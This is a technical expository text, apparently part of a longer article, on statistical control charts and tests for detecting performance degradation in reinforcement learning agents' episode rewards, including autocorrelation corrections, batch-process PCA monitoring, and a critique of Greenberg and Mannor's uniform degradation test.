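Charts that accumulate evidence have the same difficulty as averages. R. A. Johnson and M. Bagshaw studied it for CUSUM charts in 1974. According to Chin's *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods* (2008), they approximated the cumulative sum by a Wiener process, the continuous-time version of a random walk. Under this approximation, a chart with no downward drift (k = 0) has an in-control average run length of roughly h² divided by the long-run variance per step.

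With a threshold of h = 20 standard deviations, this gives a run length of 400 steps for independent data, 133 for φ = 0.5 and 21 for φ = 0.9, though the approximation is crude for short run lengths. To restore the run length to 400, the operator must raise the threshold by a factor of 1.7 for φ = 0.5 or 4.4 for φ = 0.9, and a real deterioration then takes longer to detect. The run length falls further on the usual charts with a positive k, because it grows almost exponentially with the threshold and shrinks just as fast when the long-run variance rises.

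An EWMA chart averages over a shorter stretch. On AR(1) data, the variance of that average is (1 + a)/(1 − a) times the value given by the standard formula, where a = φ(1 − λ). With λ = 0.2, this factor is 2.3 at φ = 0.5 and 6.1 at φ = 0.9. The nominal 3-sigma limits therefore flag about 5% of healthy points at φ = 0.5 and 23% at φ = 0.9.

*Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* nevertheless reports that the EWMA chart's ability to detect shifts in the mean is quite robust to correlation. This result concerns how fast the chart reacts to a real change. An operator still has to choose limits that keep false alarms at an acceptable level, and the standard formula doesn't give those limits.

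### Drift detectors for data streams

Machine learning software often includes detectors for changes in a data stream's distribution, which are tempting because they need little setup. Most of them also assume that the values are independent. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values, compares the means of the older and newer parts at every possible split, and reports a change if any pair of means differs by more than a bound. The bound limits false alarms when the values are independent and lie in a known range.

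On the gait model, with rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ADWIN's basic bound is too sensitive. At a common setting (a confidence parameter of 0.002), the detector reports a change when a robot that has walked steadily for 500 steps takes only eight uneven steps in a row. A healthy robot's uneven gait usually lasts much longer than that, so nearly every ordinary disturbance would cause a false alarm.

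KSWIN compares a sample of older values with the newest ones using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which can detect any kind of difference between two distributions. Its stated significance level holds if both samples are i.i.d. The Page-Hinkley detector, a relative of CUSUM, measures deviations from a running mean. It has no built-in error rate because the user picks the threshold, but a threshold that suits independent data will be too low for positively correlated rewards. As usually run, none of the three detectors takes into account that an episode has just begun, so the robot's normal acceleration can look like drift.

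### Charting forecast errors

Statisticians have proposed many remedies for autocorrelation and are still developing new ones. Malela-Majika (2026), for example, introduces two EWMA charts for manufacturing data that are dependent or follow changing patterns. A well-known approach that Layth Alwan and Harry Roberts proposed in 1988 is to chart the errors of a forecast.

The analyst first fits a time-series model to the reference data. During monitoring, the model predicts each value from the earlier ones, and the residual is the actual value minus the prediction. If the model is right, the residuals are uncorrelated and a standard chart can monitor them. The ISO standard *Control charts* (2020), which covers stationary processes, illustrates this with 50 daily measurements of coolant viscosity in an aluminium mill. The measurements are clearly correlated, but a model that predicts each one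 from values up to four days earlier leaves 46 residuals with no visible correlation, all within 3-sigma limits.

The drawback of charting residuals is that the forecast adapts to the fault. In an AR(1) process with mean zero, the residual is x_t − φx_{t−1}. When the mean falls by d, the first residual after the change also falls by d. From then on, the previous value is lower too, so the forecast drops by φd and the residuals are only (1 − φ)d below their original level. Chin calls this forecast recovery.

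According to Mulder and colleagues' run-length formula, a Shewhart chart of the residuals needs about 124 points to detect a shift of one process standard deviation at φ = 0.5 and about 223 at φ = 0.9, compared with 44 for independent data. They also found that a Shewhart chart of the raw data, once its limits are adjusted, detects shifts about equally fast at every φ except large positive ones. So at moderate correlations, a Shewhart chart loses much of its power to detect shifts when it is run on residuals.

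Better charts use the pattern that a shift leaves in the residuals, which is a large first error followed by many small ones. The CUSCORE chart does this by weighting each residual by the size of the error expected at that point. Chin compares charts with an in-control average run length of 500 on AR(1) data with φ = 0.9. After a shift of four standard deviations of the noise, a CUSCORE takes 8 points on average to signal, and the best EWMA of the residuals takes 29. After a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, both are slow, with the CUSCORE taking 138 points and the EWMA 130.

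Residual charts are also sensitive to errors in the model. Suppose the true φ is 0.9 and the analyst's estimate is 0.8. The residuals then have a correlation of only 0.14 at lag 1, but it fades so slowly that the long-run variance of their mean is 3.8 times what it would be if they were independent. Limits that assume independence would have a false alarm rate of about 12% on a long average of these residuals.

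The rewards violate the usual model's assumption that one set of parameters fits the entire series. AR(1) has one mean, one φ and one noise variance, and more elaborate standard models also keep their coefficients fixed. Sometimes that is good enough. In the first gait model, the best forecast after a reward of x is 1.8 + 0.99(x − 1.8) at every step, even though the mean and variance change after each reset. In Pendulum, however, the model would use a single noise variance for both the swing-up and the balancing, so the quiet and noisy steps would again share one pair of limits.

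Residual charts don't inherently need this restriction. ISO lists as one of their advantages that they can handle nonstationary data, provided the data can be modeled. An analyst with reference data from many episodes could fit a separate forecast for each step, or could chart the errors of a learned value function, which is another kind of forecast.

### Adjusting the limits

The other classical approach corrects the limits and leaves the data unchanged. For a mean of n values, the correction requires only the variance formula derived above. At φ = 0.5 and n = 5, the limits must be 1.49 times as wide as the standard ones.

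For the EWMA, N. F. Zhang proposed such a correction in 1998 under the name EWMAST, an EWMA chart for stationary processes. It plots the same average as before but computes its variance from the estimated autocorrelations:

Var(E_t) ≈ σ² × λ/(2 − λ) × [1 + 2 × Σ ρ_k(1 − λ)^k, for k = 1, 2, …].

The operator thus needs no time-series model. In practice, the sum stops at some lag M, with a small correction for the truncation. ISO repeats a recommendation to use λ = 0.2 and M = 25 when at least 100 reference values are available. Stopping at lag 25 is not a serious problem even for rewards that stay correlated over many steps, because the weight at that lag is only 0.8^25, or about 0.004, and later lags get even less. A chart with λ = 0.05 needs more lags, since 0.95^25 is still 0.28.

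Cheng and colleagues searched for the λ and the limits that detect a given shift fastest while keeping the in-control average run length at 370. The table gives the average number of points needed to detect each shift, with λ and the limits (in standard deviations of E_t) in brackets. Shifts are in standard deviations of the process.

| φ | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1.5 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
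| 0.25 | 38 (0.05; 2.43) | 7.2 (0.2; 2.80) | 2.1 (0.7; 2.98) |
| 0.50 | 58 (0.05; 2.36) | 10.9 (0.2; 2.71) | 2.5 (1; 2.98) |
| 0.75 | 104 (0.05; 2.23) | 19.1 (0.1; 2.41) | 3.2 (1; 2.90) |
| 0.90 | 176 (0.05; 2.04) | 35.9 (0.05; 2.04) | 4.2 (1; 2.71) |

Correct limits keep false alarms down, but detection still slows as φ rises. Much of this slowdown is unavoidable because correlated values carry less information about their mean. For large shifts in strongly correlated data, the best choice is λ = 1, which makes the chart a Shewhart chart with adjusted limits.

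Experts disagree on whether to adjust the control limits or chart residuals. Zhang (1999), in *Comparisons of Control Charts for Autocorrelated Data*, notes that a residual chart sometimes detects less than a chart of the raw data, and ISO recommends EWMAST for stationary processes. Chin concentrates on residual charts, arguing that they generally perform better and are easier to design. The gap may be small when both are well tuned. At φ = 0.9, with an average of 500 points between false alarms, Cheng and colleagues' best EWMAST takes 40 points to detect a shift of 1.5 process standard deviations. Chin's figures for the best EWMA of residuals also give about 40, after converting from standard deviations of the noise and interpolating.

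A hundred points can be too few to estimate the autocorrelations well. ISO's worked example simulates an AR(1) process with φ = 0.5 and variance 1, estimates everything from the first 100 points, and gets a standard deviation of 0.24 for the EWMA. The formula with the true autocorrelations gives 0.51, so the example's limits are less than half as wide as they should be. With 10,000 reference episodes, this kind of error is not much of a concern.

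Rewards within an episode are generally not stationary, and a larger reference dataset does not fix this. ISO's final draft defines a stationary series as one with a constant mean, a constant variance and a covariance that depends only on how far apart two values are in the series. The sum in EWMAST requires a single autocorrelation, ρ_k, for each lag k, and these rewards generally don't have one.

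Averaging the correlations over the episode doesn't solve this, even if every step has mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the rewards are independent in the first half of a long episode and follow an AR(1) process with φ = 0.9 in the second half. The averaged autocorrelation at lag k is then half of 0.9^k, and with λ = 0.2 the limits are 1.9 times the standard width. In the independent half, they lie 5.7 standard deviations of the EWMA from the mean, so the chart detects very little. In the correlated half, they lie only 2.3 standard deviations from the mean, and 2.2% of healthy points cross them, eight times the intended rate.

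### Spacing out and batching the data

The simplest remedy is to sample the rewards less often. If the monitor keeps only every hundredth reward of the gait model, the correlation between neighbouring rewards late in an episode falls from 0.99 to 0.37. Keeping every 300th reward lowers it to 0.05 but leaves only about three rewards from an episode of 1,000 steps. ISO warns that the discarded data may include important events. For a robot, such an event could be a stumble and its recovery.

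Using batch means wastes less data. The analyst cuts the series into consecutive blocks, averages each one and charts the averages. For stationary processes that meet certain regularity conditions, these averages become independent and normal as the blocks grow. Stronger correlation requires longer blocks. In an AR(1) process with φ = 0.9, the means of neighbouring blocks have a correlation of 0.25 with blocks of 25 values and 0.05 with blocks of 100. With φ = 0.99, blocks of 100 still have a correlation of 0.54, and reducing it to 0.06 takes blocks of about 1,000.

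With rewards this strongly correlated, a block must be as long as a HalfCheetah episode for the batch means to be nearly uncorrelated. The 25-step HalfCheetah averages are batch means, and they remain correlated over hundreds of steps. Blocks shorter than an episode also start at different points in it, so their means and variances differ. A block that covers exactly one episode avoids both problems if whole episodes are i.i.d., as Greenberg and Mannor assume.

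## Does it help to treat each episode as one observation?

If episodes are i.i.d., so are their returns. Dependence among the rewards within an episode affects how much the return varies, but an analyst can measure that variation directly as the standard deviation of the returns in the reference dataset. A chart with one point per episode therefore satisfies the usual i.i.d. assumption, and the analyst doesn't have to model individual steps.

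Researchers who compare learning algorithms also rely on independent totals. In the usual reference, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) consider it reasonable to assume that performance measurements are independent. Greenberg and Mannor cite this guide as an example of treating a whole episode as one sample, but each of its samples is a training run. Colas and colleagues train each algorithm many times from different random seeds and score each run by its average return over, for example, 20 evaluation episodes. Someone who monitors a single frozen agent needs reference episodes from that agent, not results from other training runs.

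Their advice on choosing a test only partly applies here. Of the six tests they compared, they recommend Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal variances. At a nominal 5% level, it still gave false positives about 10% of the time when one of the distributions was skewed. They also warn against bootstrap tests, which resample the data to estimate how much an average varies, when there are fewer than 50 runs, because a small sample is a poor substitute for the true distribution. That warning hardly applies with 10,000 reference episodes. An analyst can repeatedly draw 35 returns at random, average them, and set the limit at the 5th percentile of those averages, even if the returns are skewed or have two peaks.

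*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a later proposal by Agarwal and colleagues, the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs before averaging. Discarding them makes comparisons of algorithms less sensitive to outliers, but the interquartile mean would be a bad statistic for a safety monitor. If the share of episodes in which a robot falls rises from 5% to 20%, all the falls are still in the discarded bottom quarter, and the interquartile mean hardly changes.

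### The wait for an alarm

A chart of returns can't raise an alarm before an episode ends. If a robot breaks a leg at step 100 of a 1,000-step episode and gets no reward afterwards, the chart won't show any sign of it until the episode ends, 900 steps later.

Smaller deteriorations take many episodes to detect. Suppose the mean return falls by d standard deviations and the analyst knows the healthy mean and standard deviation. For a one-sided 5% test to detect the fall with 90% power, the number of episodes n must be at least

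((1.645 + 1.282)/d)²,

where 1.645 and 1.282 are the points that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 5% and 10%. A drop of half a standard deviation requires 35 episodes. A quarter of a standard deviation requires 138, and a full one requires 9. Only a drop of about three standard deviations is large enough for a single episode to suffice.

In the first gait model, the return of a 1,000-step episode has a mean of about 1,820 and a standard deviation of about 161. A drop of half a standard deviation is therefore a loss of about 4%, and detecting it takes 35 episodes, or 35,000 steps. For an insulin controller with day-long episodes, 35 episodes would take five weeks.

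Colas and colleagues need larger samples than a monitor does to detect the same effect. In their simulations with normal distributions, a t-test detected a difference of half a standard deviation 69% of the time with 50 runs per algorithm and 94% of the time with 100. They need more data because they estimate both means from limited samples and test for a difference in either direction, whereas a monitor with thousands of reference episodes has only one uncertain mean and tests only for a decline.

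The figure of 35 episodes applies to a single test at a time chosen in advance. A monitor that checks after every episode needs a stricter limit. To keep the risk of any false alarm in 50 healthy episodes at 5%, a Shewhart chart's false alarm probability can be only about 0.001 per episode. The chart then takes about 200 episodes on average to detect a drop of half a standard deviation. A CUSUM with k = 0.25 and a comparable false alarm rate takes about 31, according to Siegmund's approximation, a standard formula for a CUSUM's average run length. Both charts ignore when in the episode the rewards fell, which further reduces their power.

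### Batch-process monitoring

Chemical engineers were already working with similar data from batch processes in the early 1990s. In a batch process, workers load a vessel with ingredients, take it through a planned sequence of temperatures and pressures, and empty it. The measurements follow roughly the same curve in each batch, much as rewards do in each episode.

Nomikos and MacGregor (1994), in *Monitoring Batch Processes Using Multiway Principal Component Analysis*, arrange batch-process data in a three-dimensional block, with axes for batches, variables and time. They unfold the block into a flat table with one row per batch. In their simulation of a reactor that makes synthetic rubber, nine variables at 200 time points give each batch a row of 1,800 numbers. They standardise every column, which removes the average curve and puts all the variables and times on the same scale. If each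 batch is an episode and the only variable is the reward, a row is the T rewards of that episode. Greenberg and Mannor (2021) treat an episode as this same T-dimensional vector.

Principal component analysis then finds patterns in how the columns vary together. Each pattern is a list of weights, one per column, whose squares add up to 1. Multiplying each entry in a row by its column's weight and adding the results gives the batch's score for that pattern. Multiplying the weights by the score gives the part of the row that the pattern explains, and the rest is the residual.

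For example, suppose episodes have four steps and the only pattern has a weight of 0.5 at every step. An episode whose standardised rewards are −2, −2, −2 and −2 has a score of −4 and no residual, so it varies in a familiar way but to an unusual degree. An episode with 2, −2, 2 and −2 has a score of 0, but its squared residuals add up to 16. Healthy episodes may never vary like that. Nomikos and MacGregor therefore use one kind of chart for the scores and another for the squared residuals. The scores are often combined into a Hotelling statistic, which is the sum of the squared scores, each divided by that score's variance.

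*Multivariate SPC Charts for Monitoring Batch Processes* (Nomikos and MacGregor, 1995) applies the method to 55 batches from a DuPont polymer reactor, with ten variables measured at 100 time points. Laboratory results on quality usually arrived at least 12 hours after a batch finished. Eight of the batches were well outside the quality limit. The scores clearly separated five of these from the rest, but the other three looked normal because whatever spoiled them left no trace in the measurements. A reward monitor can likewise miss a problem that the reward doesn't measure.

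The reference data for live monitoring were 36 healthy batches. With only 36 rows and 1,000 columns, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the analysis uses principal components. It keeps three components, which explain 57% of the variation, and leaves the rest in the residuals. For an agent's rewards, this is an alternative to averaging over blocks of 25 steps.

But the patterns describe how healthy batches vary, and a fault need not resemble healthy variation. *Thresholded Multivariate Principal Component Analysis for Multi-channel Profile Monitoring* (2016) argues that this kind of dimension reduction may be reasonable for fitting curves under normal operation but is ineffective for monitoring. In the DuPont data, batch 49 differed from the others mainly between time points 50 and 65, when most variables normally stay flat. The weights at those time points are small, so the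 batch's scores looked ordinary and only the residuals revealed the problem. An agent that balances a pole almost perfectly also has long quiet stretches, and a monitor that used only the scores might miss a fault during one.

### Batches that are still running

Computing a score requires a value in every column, but halfway through a batch half of the columns are empty. Nomikos and MacGregor consider it most correct to build a separate model for each time point, using only the data available by then, but they thought this would take too much computing and storage for long batches with many variables. Storage is no longer much of a problem when the only variable is the reward. With 1,000 steps, the weights for one pattern at all time points come to 500,500 numbers, or about 4 megabytes.

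They also propose three ways to fill in the future and use a single model. In the four-step example, suppose the first two standardised rewards are −2 and −1. The score then depends on what the analyst assumes about the remaining two:

| Assumption about the remaining steps | Values filled in | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The batch returns to normal | 0, 0 | −1.5 |
| The latest deviation persists | −1, −1 | −2.5 |
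| The remaining values fit the pattern seen so far | −1.5, −1.5 | −3 |

Assuming a return to normal makes the scores slow to react, especially early in a batch, although the residuals still show a fault quickly. Assuming the latest deviation persists makes the scores react faster and the residuals more slowly. Nomikos and MacGregor report that this assumption worked well in most cases they investigated. The pattern-based method gives scores close to their final values once at least 10% of the batch is complete, but before that it can produce large scores for no good reason.

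In the rubber simulation, Nomikos and MacGregor assumed that deviations persist. They tested a batch in which one ingredient contained 30% more impurities than normal from the start, and the charts flagged it within the first 15 of 200 time points. In another batch the impurities rose by 50% halfway through, and the residuals gave the clearest signal. None of the reference batches had contained such a sudden change. The delay until the end of an episode therefore comes from reducing the episode to its return. A monitor can treat episodes as independent units and still raise an alarm in the middle of one.

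The limits on these charts also suit signals that change from step to step. Nomikos and MacGregor run every reference batch through the monitor as if it were live and record its scores and residuals at each time point. They use these to calculate a separate limit for each time point, so the limits are wider where healthy batches vary more. But setting the right false-alarm rate at each time point does not control the risk of a false alarm over a whole batch. In the rubber simulation, the squared residuals of a healthy test batch crossed the 95% limit at 5 of the 200 time points and the 99% limit at 2.

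Another way of unfolding the data avoids guessing future values. Ündey, Ertunç and Çınar (2003), in *Online Batch/Fed-Batch Process Performance Monitoring, Quality Prediction, and Variable-Contribution Analysis for Diagnosis*, give every time point of every batch its own row and every variable a column, so a row is complete as soon as the sensors are read. This helps when many sensors have related readings. With rewards alone, the table has just one column, so no row shows the dependence between steps.

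*Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025) describes a method for large numbers of data streams with another kind of missing data. It computes scores for the components it can observe and draws scores for the others at random from historical ones. An analyst could similarly complete an unfinished episode many times with the endings of reference episodes. This would show how uncertain the final score still is, which a single filled-in value does not. The endings would have to come from episodes with similar beginnings, because otherwise the simulation would not account for how later rewards depend on earlier ones.

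### Profiles and cycles

In profile monitoring, the analyst fits a model to each batch of data and watches for changes in the fit from one batch to the next. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (Wu and Apley, 2026) describes this approach, citing a 2004 paper by Woodall and colleagues. For a robot, the model might be a straight line relating motor effort to speed. Each episode then supplies an intercept and a slope, and a worn motor could flatten the line. These two numbers retain more information than the episode's return, and they may help with diagnosis.

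With a standard profile chart, the analyst waits for the batch, here an episode, to finish. An analyst can fit the model to an unfinished episode, but the estimates may be poor. If the profile is a straight line of reward against time and the errors are independent, the standard error of the slope is 2.8 times as large when estimated from the first half of an episode as from the whole episode. The chart therefore needs wider limits early in the episode, so it can detect only large changes at that stage.

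Cycle-based monitoring applies the same idea to machines that repeat one movement. A stamping press, for example, may record the force on its tool throughout each stroke, giving one curve per part. Greenberg and Mannor mention a 2005 paper by Zhou, Jin and Jin as an example of work on cyclic signals. The paper uses a multivariate control chart whose sensitivity, as the title indicates, depends on the direction of the change. A chart that takes one vector per cycle must wait for the cycle to finish unless it has a rule for handling the missing part. This delay hardly matters for a press that completes a stroke every second, but it matters a great deal for a car whose episode is an hour-long drive.

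Some newer profile methods use patterns chosen in advance instead of learning them from healthy data. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* describes one that converts each curve into Haar coefficients and monitors them with a Hotelling statistic. These coefficients compare the average over one stretch of the curve with the average over the next. The patterns aren't biased towards the ways healthy episodes vary. Many also cover only a short stretch, so their coefficients are final long before the episode ends. In a 1,000-step episode, a monitor can compare steps 1 to 50 with steps 51 to 100 as soon as step 100 is over.

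Control limits are harder to set with one observation per episode, because 300 episodes give only 300 observations even if they contain 300,000 rewards. Wu and Apley study this problem for charts that monitor prediction models. An earlier method by Zhang and colleagues sets aside part of the data to calculate the control limit. Wu and Apley note that for a false alarm rate of 0.001, that part must contain far more than 1,000 observations. They instead use all the data both to fit the model and to set the limit. An outer bootstrap loop redraws the training sample to account for errors in the fitted model, and an inner loop simulates future data. A simple version of this underestimates how much the chart's statistic varies, so they add a correction. Their derivation assumes i.i.d. observations. Single rewards are not i.i.d., so a version for agents would probably have to resample whole episodes.

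### Episodes of unequal length

These methods assume that step 150 corresponds to the same stage of every episode. Real batches and episodes can run at different speeds, and some end early. A common remedy for differences in speed is dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses a recording's time axis until its features line up with those of a reference. *Real-time Monitoring of Functional Data* (2022) cites methods that do this after a batch has finished and others that do it in real time.

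Warping makes sense if a reaction can take a little longer without harming the product. For an agent, slowness may itself be the fault. If a robot used to reach full speed in 100 steps and now needs 150, warping lines up the two curves and hides the slowdown. A monitor that uses warping should therefore also chart how much stretching each episode needed.

When episodes end early, an analyst can pad them to a common length, but the result depends on the padding value. Zeros work well for a walking robot that earns positive rewards and would earn nothing after a fall. They mislead when rewards are negative. If each step gives a reward of −5, a 200-step episode has a return of −1,000, but an agent that crashes at step 50 gets −250, which looks like a great improvement. Such a task needs a penalty for crashing, or padding that gives −5 for each missing step.

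Filling in the missing steps with normal values is worse, although it is one way to handle a batch that is still running. An unfinished episode may still return to normal, but one that ended in a fall will not, so replacing the steps after the fall with healthy averages makes the data look as if the robot had kept walking.

Leaving the missing steps out creates survivor bias. Suppose a healthy episode lasts 200 steps, and that 80% of episodes earn 1 per step while the other 20% earn 0.5. The mean reward is 0.9 at every step. Then something changes, and the weak episodes now end at step 100. Performance has fallen, but some measures improve:

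| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 180 | 170 |
| Mean reward at step 150 among episodes still running | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Mean reward at step 150, counting ended episodes as 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Total reward divided by total steps | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| Share of episodes that continue past step 100 | 100% | 80% |

After the change, the mean reward at step 150 rises to 1.0 because only strong episodes get that far. A chart designed to detect low rewards at that step therefore becomes less likely to raise an alarm. Dividing the total reward by the total number of steps doesn't solve the problem, because weak episodes now contribute fewer steps to the average.

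The mean return drops by only 10, while the standard deviation of the returns grows from 40 to 60. A one-sided 5% test of the mean would need about 200 episodes to detect this drop with 90% power. Episode length is a much better signal. No healthy episode ended at step 100, so the first one that does proves that something changed. On average this happens in the fifth episode after the change, and the monitor can raise the alarm at that step.

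Episode length also needs interpretation. In a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal, shorter episodes may mean that the agent has become faster, so the monitor should record why each episode ended as well as when.

Early endings can also cause false alarms when many agents run in parallel. Suppose 100 healthy robots start together, and 20 of them normally fall at step 100 while the others continue to step 200. A chart that adds each return as it arrives begins with 20 low returns in a row. The returns are independent, but their order of arrival depends on their values. Adding them in the order the episodes started removes this bias, although a finished episode may have to wait for an earlier one that is still running.

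## How can a test use the dependence within an episode?

A return gives every reward in the episode the same weight. Suppose an episode has two steps with independent rewards, whose standard deviations are 1 and 10. If both mean rewards fall by 1, the mean return falls by 2, which is about a fifth of the return's standard deviation of 10.05. The mean of the first reward falls by one full standard deviation of that reward, so an operator would detect the change sooner by ignoring the second reward.

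Greenberg and Mannor keep both rewards but weight them according to the within-episode covariance Σ0. They derive the weights from a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are with and without a deterioration.

### The uniform degradation test

If nothing has changed, a stream of n rewards, X, has a known mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, built from repeated copies of μ0 and Σ0. Under the alternative, which Greenberg and Mannor call uniform degradation, every mean is lower by the same amount ε and the covariance is unchanged. For now, we assume that the rewards are jointly normal.

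In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that a threshold on the likelihood ratio is the best way to choose between two fully specified hypotheses. No other test with the same false alarm probability has more power. A normal vector with mean m has a density proportional to exp(−½(X − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(X − m)), where ᵀ marks a transpose. Let 1 also stand for a column of n ones. Twice the logarithm of the ratio, healthy over degraded, is then

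(X − μ + ε1)ᵀΣ⁻¹(X − μ + ε1) − (X − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(X − μ) = 2ε · 1ᵀΣ⁻¹(X − μ) + ε² · 1ᵀΣ⁻¹1.

The data enter only through 1ᵀΣ⁻¹X, and everything else is constant. The best test therefore computes

s = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹X

and raises an alarm when s is below a threshold. This is the uniform degradation test, or UDT. The statistic is just a weighted sum of the rewards, and the weight of each reward is the sum of its row in the inverse covariance matrix, as Greenberg puts it in his plain-language account. For independent rewards, the weight is 1 divided by the variance. The two rewards in the opening example get weights of 1 and 0.01.

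Neither s nor its threshold depends on ε, so the same test is best for small and large falls alike. The user of a CUSUM, by contrast, has to choose in advance which size of shift to look for. Greenberg and Mannor reach this result by a longer route, in which ε can take any value above some minimum and the ratio uses the most likely one. Neyman and Pearson's result doesn't cover such a maximised ratio in general, but the conclusion holds anyway because one test is best for each single ε. The longer route also has a useful by-product, an estimate of how far the rewards have fallen:

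ε̂ = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − X) / 1ᵀΣ⁻¹1.

Statisticians know this formula as generalised least squares.

When every mean falls by ε, s falls by ε · 1ᵀΣ⁻¹1. The variance of s is 1ᵀΣ⁻¹1, so this is a drop of ε√(1ᵀΣ⁻¹1) standard deviations. In the opening example, a fall of 1 in every mean lowers s by 1.005 standard deviations, while the return falls by 0.199 of its own standard deviations.

Real rewards are rarely normal, and then some other test may be better. Greenberg and Mannor prove that over many episodes the UDT is still at least as powerful as a test on the mean reward. The weighted sums of different episodes are i.i.d., so by the central limit theorem their total is approximately normal whatever happens within an episode. Given enough episodes, both tests detect any fixed fall almost surely. To keep the comparison informative, the proof lets the fall shrink as ε/√K while the number of episodes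 K grows. The power then tends to

Φ(q + εT/√(1ᵀΣ0 1)) for the mean, and Φ(q + ε√(1ᵀΣ0⁻¹ 1)) for the UDT,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable and q is −1.645 for a 5% test. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second is never smaller than the first.

The theorem applies to tests that look back over many episodes, so it guarantees little for a window of three. It drops the assumption of normality but still requires that the fall be uniform and the covariance unchanged.

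### Testing before the episode ends

After τ0 steps of an episode, the covariance matrix of the rewards so far is the upper left τ0 by τ0 block of Σ0. The monitor inverts this block and uses the row sums of the inverse as the weights for the current episode. Like Nomikos and MacGregor's separate models for each time point, this avoids filling in the rewards that have not yet been observed.

The weights of the early steps change as the episode goes on. Take two steps with variances 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.8, so that the covariance is 1.6:

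```
Σ0 =   1    1.6        Σ0⁻¹ =    2.78   −1.11
       1.6  4                   −1.11    0.69
```

After the first step, the relevant block is the number 1, so the first reward has weight 1. After the second step, the row sums are 1.67 and −0.42. The rewards in a stream with one complete episode and the first reward of the next therefore have weights 1.67, −0.42 and 1.

The negative weight means that the formula counts a relatively high second reward as evidence of deterioration. This makes sense because, in a healthy episode, a first reward that is 1 below normal usually precedes a second reward that is 1.6 below normal, whereas a uniform fall of 1 lowers both by 1. If the second reward is less far below normal than the first reward predicts, a uniform fall is the more likely explanation.

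If the fall is uniform and the rewards are normal, more data never reduce the power of the UDT. In this example, a fall of 1 lowers s by 1 standard deviation after the first step and by 1.12 after the second. The same fall lowers the plain sum by 1 standard deviation after the first step but by only 0.70 after the second.

### How much the weights add

Greenberg and Mannor measure the advantage over the mean by the power gain

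G² = (1ᵀΣ0⁻¹1)(1ᵀΣ0 1)/T².

G² is the square of the ratio between the two drops, each measured in standard deviations. The number of episodes a test needs is inversely proportional to the square of its drop, so a test on the mean needs G² times as many episodes as the UDT to reach the same power. The table gives G² for three kinds of two-step episode.

| Variances | Correlation | Weights | 1ᵀΣ0⁻¹1 | 1ᵀΣ0 1 | G² |
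|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 100 | 0 | 1 and 0.01 | 1.01 | 101 | 25.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.8 | 0.56 and 0.56 | 1.11 | 3.6 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.8 | 1.67 and −0.42 | 1.25 | 8.2 | 2.56 |

With a G² of 25.5, the UDT has a 58% chance of detecting a fall that a 5% test on the mean has a 10% chance of detecting. If the variances differed by a factor of 100,000, as they can in Pendulum, two independent steps would give a G² of about 25,000.

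The second row contradicts a claim in the paper. According to Greenberg and Mannor,

G² = 1 + Σ w_ij(λ_i − λ_j)²,

where the λ are the eigenvalues of Σ0 (the factors by which the matrix stretches its own special directions, the eigenvectors) and the weights w_ij are all positive. Any two unequal eigenvalues would then bring a gain. But the eigenvalues in the second row are 1.8 and 0.2, and G² is exactly 1. It stays at 1 for any correlation, because equal variances give both steps the same weight.

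The last line of the proof wrongly assumes that the entries of an eigenvector never add up to zero. Here the eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the entries of the second add up to zero. The w_ij are therefore non-negative but not always positive, and here the one that multiplies the difference between the eigenvalues is zero. The proof that the UDT is at least as good as the mean doesn't depend on this step, and it also gives the correct condition for a gain. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality becomes an equality exactly when the vector of ones is an eigenvector of Σ0, so the weights bring a gain in all other cases.

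The vector of ones is an eigenvector of Σ0 when all rows of Σ0 have the same sum. The sum of row t is the covariance between the reward at step t and the return, so the UDT improves on the mean only if some rewards have a higher covariance with the return than others.

Weighting the rewards therefore helps little when they are strongly dependent but stationary. If rewards follow a stationary AR(1) process with φ = 0.9 for 1,000 steps, the rows have almost the same sum except near the two ends of the episode, and G² is 1.008. Even φ = 0.99 gives only 1.08. An analyst still has to account for such dependence when setting the threshold. Large gains require variances or correlations that change during the episode.

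Using the dependence also gains nothing if the agent receives a single reward at the end, such as 1 for winning a board game and 0 for losing it. The earlier rewards are always 0, so they have no variance. The only nonzero entry of Σ0 is therefore in its bottom-right corner, and the matrix has no inverse. If the analyst removes the constant steps, one reward remains and G² = (1/v) × v = 1, where v is its variance. The UDT is then a test on the return. Before the game ends, the analyst can learn nothing from the rewards unless one is nonzero when it should be 0.

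A common way to handle a matrix without an inverse is to add a small number to its diagonal. If two steps have variances 0 and 1, adding 0.0001 to each gives weights of about 10,000 and 1 and a G² of about 2,500. But the large weight multiplies a reward that is always 0, so the test still uses only the final reward and the apparent gain is not real.

### Falls that are not uniform

Greenberg and Mannor expect rewards to fall roughly uniformly across an episode when a constant cost or the cost of each action rises. They changed the gravity, the robot's mass and the cost of force in HalfCheetah, and found that some of these changes lowered the rewards fairly evenly, while others lowered them mostly during part of the episode.

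The UDT can fail badly if only part of the episode is affected. Suppose that in the example with variances 1 and 4, only the second mean reward falls, by 2. Its weight is negative, so s rises by 0.83, away from the alarm threshold. The chance of detecting this fall in one episode is 0.8%, below the test's false alarm probability of 5%. Collecting more episodes lowers the chance of detection further.

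A large positive weight on one step can also make a fault harder to detect. In the first gait model, all robots start with a steady gait, so the reward at step 1 has a variance of only 0.002 and gets 93% of the total weight. In theory, G² is about 14. If a fault doubles the probability that a steady gait turns uneven, from 0.002 to 0.004 per step, the mean return of a 1,000-step episode falls by 126, or 0.78 standard deviations. But the fault barely affects the reward at step 1, so s falls by only 0.24 standard deviations. The UDT would need about ten times as many episodes to detect the fault as a test based on the mean.

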